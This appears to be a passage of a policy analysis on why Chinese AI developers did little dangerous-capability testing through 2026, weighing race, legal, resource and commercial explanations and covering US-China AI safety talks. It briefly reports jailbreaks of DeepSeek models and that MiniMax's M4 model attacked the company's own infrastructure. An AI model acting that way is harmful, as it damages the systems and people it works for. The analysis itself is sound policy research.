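The best evidence for the race explanation would be a memo or an employee's account of a Chinese company cancelling a safety test to keep up with the United States. The developers' technical reports and the outside evaluations of their models contain nothing like this. The closest thing to insider testimony comes from the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where several people told the Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They were talking about a shortage of chips, and Graylin doesn't name a company, model or cancelled test.

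DeepSeek's 2026 policy makes the strictness of its release reviews depend on rivals' models. But the rule applies to rivals of any nationality, and a strong open-weight model from another Chinese company can loosen the review more than a closed American model can.

The lack of a document doesn't prove much, because a company would have little reason to write such a decision down. Pressure to keep up could also have stopped a company from ever hiring a testing team, leaving no test to cancel. The explanation therefore has to be judged against others by how well it fits the timing of events and the differences between companies.

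| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Race framing | Less testing after race talk took off, at Chinese and American companies alike |
| Domestic law | Many content-safety tests and few dangerous-capability evaluations, until the rules change |
| Scarce staff and computing power | More testing at richer companies, and more as a company's resources grow |
| Competition at home | Releases and restrictions that follow domestic rivals and revenue |
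| Late arrival at dangerous capability | Little testing until models become dangerous, then tests of whichever dangerous ability appears first |

### Before and after January 2025

The sudden alarm in early 2025 about a race can't explain why R1 launched without safety results, because R1 caused the alarm. DeepSeek had finished the model and its paper before the alarm began.

DeepSeek and Alibaba had each published content-safety results for an early model and stopped before R1 came out. DeepSeek's January 2024 paper on its first large language model reported results on 2,400 safety questions that the company had written itself. Its December 2024 report on V3 had no comparable test. Alibaba's mid-2024 report on Qwen2 compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on requests involving crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, but its Qwen2.5 report that December had no such comparison.

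This evidence comes from only two companies, and the early tests did not cover dangerous capabilities. The reaction to R1 came too late to have caused these omissions, but a sense of competition that predates R1 could have contributed. The United States had been restricting chip exports since 2022, and Liang was already comparing Chinese AI with American AI in 2024.

### Different companies in the same race

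Moonshot and Alibaba hear the same speeches about a national race and face the same American rivals. In autumn 2026 each restricted the hacking ability of its new flagship model, but only Moonshot published scores showing how much difference the restrictions made. The pressure they share can't explain why Moonshot was more open.

DeepSeek is an even better test, because it is the company people most often associate with China's national ambitions. Graylin thinks its valuation depends on its status as a national champion and on expected state support. If race framing led companies to neglect safety, the effect should be strongest at DeepSeek. Its record up to 2025 fits that prediction. But in December 2026 it adopted a detailed policy on when to withhold weights, while Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax have no known comparable policy.

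Talk of a national race doesn't prevent a company from testing for dangerous capabilities. American companies are in the same race, and the US president openly uses it as an argument against slowing down. Yet the Future of Life Institute's experts graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well above DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai for assessing risks.

A defender of the race explanation could reply that only the leaders are in a position to be careful. The American grades give this some support, since Meta and xAI were behind the three leaders and got lower grades. But their main rivals were other American companies, so this would be an effect of falling behind in a market rather than in a national race. Meta is also one of the world's richest companies, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain its low grade.

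### Law that rewards content-safety tests

The law is a good explanation for the *kind* of testing Chinese companies did. It requires tests for prohibited content, and in China Unicom's test, R1 refused questions about core socialist values far more often than questions about discrimination. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Graylin found that developers follow the government's rules but already consider them a burden. Few would therefore be eager to add tests that nobody requires.

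However, the lack of a legal requirement can't fully explain why a developer didn't run a test. The US government also relies on voluntary testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June 2026 executive order that encourages but doesn't require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. The leading American companies were testing for dangerous capabilities well before that order.

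The law is also a poor explanation for what changed in late 2026. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek went beyond content safety although no binding Chinese rule yet required it. They may have expected new rules, but Moonshot's filtering probably began before the government proposed export controls on hacking tools.

Paul Triolo, who also wrote about the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, saw signs that the Chinese idea of safety was broadening to include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. He described a growing network of institutions that could test for these risks, with Shanghai AI Laboratory doing much of the technical work. But there was little public evidence that the laboratory had any legal power to demand a company's model before release, or that its findings affected regulators' decisions.

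### Staff, computing power and chip controls

Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe. They reasoned that a developer with too few chips uses them first for training and paying customers, and runs safety tests on what is left. Some added that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power.

The chip shortage is real. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that the chips are roughly two generations behind the international leaders. Chinese developers therefore still train most of their frontier models on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad. Engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, which leaves them less time to build safety tests.

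But the people making this argument want export controls lifted, and many safety tests need very little computing power. Cisco's attacks on R1 cost less than $50, and FAR.AI got past V4 Pro's safeguards with a jailbreak that was already online. If a company uses 1 per cent of its computing power for safety tests and export controls halve its total, the same tests would take 2 per cent, which is hardly a reason to skip them.

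A thorough dangerous-capability evaluation is more expensive because it may involve long simulated attacks, repeated attempts, retrained copies of the model and specialists in biology or security. A shortage of people could seriously hinder a start-up, even one with enough chips.

Comparing the companies doesn't support this explanation either. Alibaba is much larger than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet it published less about its newest model's hacking ability. DeepSeek's history fits the explanation better. It took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, paid for an independent assessment that appeared in November, and published its risk policy in December. The money may have helped, but the new investors may also have wanted a policy, and the company's models had become more dangerous in the meantime.

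If chip controls reduced testing, the national rivalry would be partly responsible, even if no Chinese executive ever thought about it, because Washington adopted the controls to slow a competitor. Chip controls are the most plausible way the race could have affected Chinese safety tests, but nobody has measured the effect. A researcher could measure it by comparing how much time and computing power a company gave to testing before and after it gained or lost access to chips.

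### Competition between Chinese companies

Chinese developers have many reasons to hurry that don't involve the United States. Graylin reported that the Shanghai conference featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later, as weaker companies dropped out. Text chatbots earn little in China, so the survivors increasingly depend on foreign customers. A company that delays a release by a month may therefore worry more about its survival than about national prestige.

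Release dates also suggest that the pressure on schedules came largely from domestic rivals. The Star reported that developers were preparing a wave of major models for the weeks before the Lunar New Year in 2026. DeepSeek released R1 nine days before the same holiday in 2025. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. None of this shows that a company cut a test short.

Competition at home also helps explain decisions about whether to release model weights. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Giving the weights to everyone, including American companies, would have been an odd choice if the main aim had been to win a national race. But Chinese officials see open models as a source of national influence, so commercial and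 national motives can both favor releasing weights.

Dependence on foreign customers could also encourage more safety testing. Before buying access to a model, a European bank may want evidence that it resists hijacking, and a company preparing a share listing has reasons to avoid a scandal. Commercial competition could therefore have discouraged testing when companies were competing for attention and encouraged it once they wanted large customers. Because this explanation can account for both less testing and more, it is hard to prove wrong.

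### Late arrival at dangerous capability

In mid-2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory found that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed its early-warning line for cyberattacks. A year later British and American government testers watched Kimi K3 complete a simulated attack on a company network. Moonshot and MiniMax then published results on their next models' hacking ability. They published after the danger had become obvious and concentrated on the dangerous ability that had grown most visibly, which fits the fifth explanation very well.

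It works less well for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 the same laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had reached its early-warning level in these areas. Chinese developers still published almost nothing on these areas, and the first detailed results for a DeepSeek model came from Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro in November 2026.

Waiting for danger to appear is also a problem, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies' models were then much weaker than R1. They set up tests for severe risks before they expected to find many, and DeepSeek and Alibaba could have done the same.

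Chinese developers may have thought this unnecessary because more capable American models were already available. If a closed American model had not caused a disaster, a weaker Chinese model with open weights might seem safe too, even though open weights add risk.

### More caution in a closer race

The race model predicts less safety as the gap between rivals shrinks. On Raschka's index, the gap shrank by more than a quarter between R1's release and December 2026. But Chinese developers took more precautions in the last months of that period, when Moonshot weakened its model's hacking ability, MiniMax delayed releasing M4's weights and DeepSeek wrote a policy. Ma reports that Tencent also disclosed new restrictions, and quotes Liu Wei, a researcher in Beijing, calling the trend a "defining shift" towards balancing innovation with security.

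Ma's article appeared in a state-run newspaper that wanted to show Chinese companies in a good light, but other sources also document the companies' restrictions. A stronger objection is that the gap may not have narrowed, since another analysis found that it was smallest around the time of R1. No one knows how much testing the companies would have done without American rivals, so the race could have slowed an improvement that happened anyway.

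Fudenberg and Koh's theory, in which firms stop racing once the shared risk is high enough, probably best fits the events of late 2026. M4 attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure, which gave the company an immediate reason for caution whatever its competitors were doing.

National rivalry may even have made companies more restrictive. According to the Asia Society, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models. A government that sees AI as a strategic asset has a reason to keep a powerful hacking tool at home, and MiniMax offered M4's restricted abilities only to Chinese institutions. Export controls would limit misuse abroad, but they wouldn't require companies to test their models.

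### The 2026 talks between the two governments

The two governments also began to cooperate as the competition grew closer. They held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because they were run by diplomats and security officials who lacked the technical capacity to evaluate frontier models.

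Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, seems to have frightened American officials into talking to China about safeguards. AI models' growing hacking ability may therefore have prompted both the talks and the Chinese companies' new restrictions.

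On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Graylin's contacts blamed those controls for reducing safety tests. Six days later, Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026) that the two sides had agreed on a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

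Testing joined the agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Some Chinese experts also wanted such cooperation. *Beyond the AI race*, from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, called for the two countries to discuss risk evaluation and crisis communication even while they compete.

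The talks came too late to explain most of the companies' new restrictions. Moonshot, for example, announced its filtering less than a month after the September agreement. The agreement may have made it easier for companies to discuss dangerous abilities publicly, but none of the announcements specified a test that Chinese developers had to run.

Turning the dialogue into shared tests would also be difficult. Asia Society found that in both countries the people who know how to evaluate models lack the power to act on the results. CAISI can't stop a release, and US officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluations, though it published new ones in July. China has no single body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. Graylin thought Beijing was more likely to accept proposals about hackers and biological or chemical weapons than ones about loss of control.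 A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
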